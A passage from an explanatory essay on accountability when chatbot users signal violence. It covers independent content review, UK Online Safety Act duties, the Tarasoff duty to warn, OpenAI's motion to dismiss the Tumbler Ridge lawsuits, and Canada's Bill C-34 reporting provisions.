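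Even so, independent reviewers disagree with the platform on about half or more of the disputed decisions they examine, which is a good reason to have independent review. The disagreement also fits the evidence that trained reviewers often split on hard cases, so the outside body won't always be right.

How binding an "overturned" decision is differs in each row. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice about policy. The European bodies can't impose a decision. A platform has to engage with them in good faith and normally pays the costs if the user wins, but it can still leave the ban in place. Users who want a binding decision have to go to court.

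Outside review is also slow. The European bodies have 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, and the Oversight Board's ordinary cases take months too. A comedian who wants a joke restored can tolerate that delay, but a ruling would come too late to help decide whether to call the police about the novelist. These bodies also don't hear complaints about police referrals, since they review restrictions on content and accounts and decisions not to act on users' reports. If the company sent officers to the novelist's home by mistake, he would have to complain to the company or find a lawyer.

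### Named people under UK law

Under the UK's Online Safety Act (2023), the regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company withholds the information or lies, and the manager didn't take all reasonable steps to prevent that, the manager commits an offence. In serious cases, the penalty is up to two years in prison.

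The other situation arises when Ofcom finds that a company has failed in certain duties to protect children. Ofcom can order the company to fix the failure, and ignoring the order can be a crime. Directors and managers are also guilty if they agreed to the offence, knowingly allowed it or were negligent.

Ofcom's codes of practice on illegal content, in force since March 2025, go further but carry no personal penalty. They recommend that every service name a person accountable to its board, or to whoever else runs it, for following the rules on illegal content and complaints. Large and high-risk services should also give senior managers written statements of their responsibilities. A company can use other methods if it can show that they meet its legal duties.

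Written statements of responsibility are a fairly direct remedy for the problem of many hands, because a manager can't later say that the backlog was somebody else's job. But the law doesn't make anybody personally liable for a single wrong decision about a post. That seems wise, because a manager who could go to prison for missing one attacker would want staff to report everyone. The named manager is better placed to answer for things like staffing, deadlines and training, provided they also control the budget for them.

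As passed, the Act covers search services and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that offers neither could fall outside it.

### The duty to warn

Much of the American argument over who should answer for Tumbler Ridge depends on a California case about a therapist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff.

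According to the lawsuit Tarasoff's parents later brought, Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, had the copies and Moore's notes destroyed, and ordered that nobody take further steps to detain Poddar. No one warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

American law generally doesn't require people to protect a stranger from someone else, but it makes an exception for some special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient is one of them. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.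 The court knew that therapists predict violence badly and that patients need to trust them, but it decided that confidentiality must give way when others are in danger.

Later law narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court found that a county didn't have to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill a local child, because he hadn't threatened an identifiable victim. A later California statute makes a therapist liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

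#### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI has asked a federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. It argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a version with fewer redactions became public on December 7.

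OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's behavior, saying that the plaintiffs quote selectively from the conversations and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers help OpenAI against the claim that its product encouraged her. They help less on the duty to warn, because so many refusals also gave the company many signals about her. It matters a lot how many of those signals came before staff reviewed the account in June 2025, but the reported totals don't show this.

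OpenAI had earlier asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province answers that the decision not to report was made in the United States (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

#### The plaintiffs' case

The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The province of British Columbia also accuses it of negligence and repeats the allegation that OpenAI's leaders refused a recommendation to tell the police. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province's lawyers wrote. Families who sued in April allege that the leaders refused because a report would have exposed how much violent conversation takes place on ChatGPT and endangered a stock market listing worth nearly $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal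 (2026). No court has tested any of these allegations.

Therapy is an imperfect comparison for either side. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient and treats a few dozen people at a time. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical relationship with them, and a broad duty could lead it to report thousands of harmless people. But it had every word the user typed, and its staff had already read the worrying messages and discussed what to do. A court could limit the duty to cases that a company's employees have reviewed, which would be few compared with everything its software scans. A company could then avoid the duty, though, by reviewing less.

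OpenAI's strongest argument may be that the rule for therapists requires an identifiable victim. The shooter had asked about attacking a particular mall, but she then killed her family and people at a school. If a court borrows that rule, OpenAI could win because the threats were aimed at no one in particular, even though an attack on a crowd is worse than an attack on one person. The requirement makes sense for a duty to warn the victim, since nobody can warn every person in a town, but it makes less sense for deciding whether to tell the police.

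Two other lawsuits test different parts of the argument. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The company would find it harder to claim ignorance about an account that its staff had debated. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers the lawsuit over the deactivated account that OpenAI's reviewers allegedly restored. The plaintiff says the company failed to warn people her stalker had named in his chats. Her case is closer to Tarasoff's because the possible victims were identified by name.

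As of December 8, 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a chatbot company's duty to warn. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases has ruled on a different question, what the public may read. Another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a lawsuit over a murder-suicide go ahead, but Courthouse News describes that dispute as being about whether the suit had to give way to a similar case in state court. Bond had already counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over harm involving chatbot users before September's new complaints, so a court may rule on the duty to warn in a different case first.

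A duty to warn might not save lives. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had raised homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous ones. The effect is surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy, and one study of state-level figures shouldn't settle the question. But chatbot users might also stop confiding, or move to a service that nobody monitors.

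### New laws on reporting

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026 in response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and chatbots. The maximum fine would be 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or C$20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary.

According to the Parliament of Canada's text of the bill, a chatbot company would have to tell the Commission what "criteria and processes, if any," it uses to decide whether to notify police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to say how many notifications it made, to which police forces and in what circumstances. The company would publish most of this, but not the circumstances. These provisions don't require it to notify police, and the words "if any" suggest that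 a company with no criteria could comply by saying so.

If a user expressed an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to end the conversation immediately and refer them to a crisis service staffed by people. Applying this correctly to the novelist would require software to tell his intentions from his narrator's. Ruth and Karim couldn't agree on whose intentions they were after reading everything, so a lot of fiction would probably trigger this requirement.

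British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but thought it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports.

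Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, argues for a legal duty by comparing AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering and can't set their own threshold for doing so. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a report about violence may send armed officers to someone's door the same night. A bank's report goes to a financial intelligence agency set up to sort through large numbers of reports, and the customer usually never finds out.

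In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) argue against starting with mandatory reports, because companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that may conflict with Canada's Charter of Rights. They want a regulator, rather than a company in San Francisco, to set the conditions and thresholds for reporting. They accept that OpenAI's worry about police frightening young people was "not entirely unreasonable," but object to OpenAI weighing it alone. As drafted, Bill C-34 would show a regulator how companies weigh such concerns, but it seems to leave the decision to the companies.

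The bill isn't law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that a House of Commons committee had one day of testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so its minister will largely decide which amendments pass.

American states have mostly legislated about suicide. Twelve have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, and all twelve require companies to try to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require this for users who talk about harming others. Referring users to a helpline is much milder than referring them to the police, and the users still decide whether to call.

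Under the Canadian bill, employees of a regulated company, including reviewers who lose an argument, could write to the Commission about how the company is meeting its duties and ask it to keep their names confidential. Anyone at the Commission who revealed a name could face a fine. Karim couldn't use this to get the novelist reported in time, but he could tell the regulator that executives often refuse referrals their investigators recommend, which nobody could learn from the published number of notifications. The bill also lets the government add to what companies must disclose, so the government could later require them to count the cases their staff debated and didn't refer.
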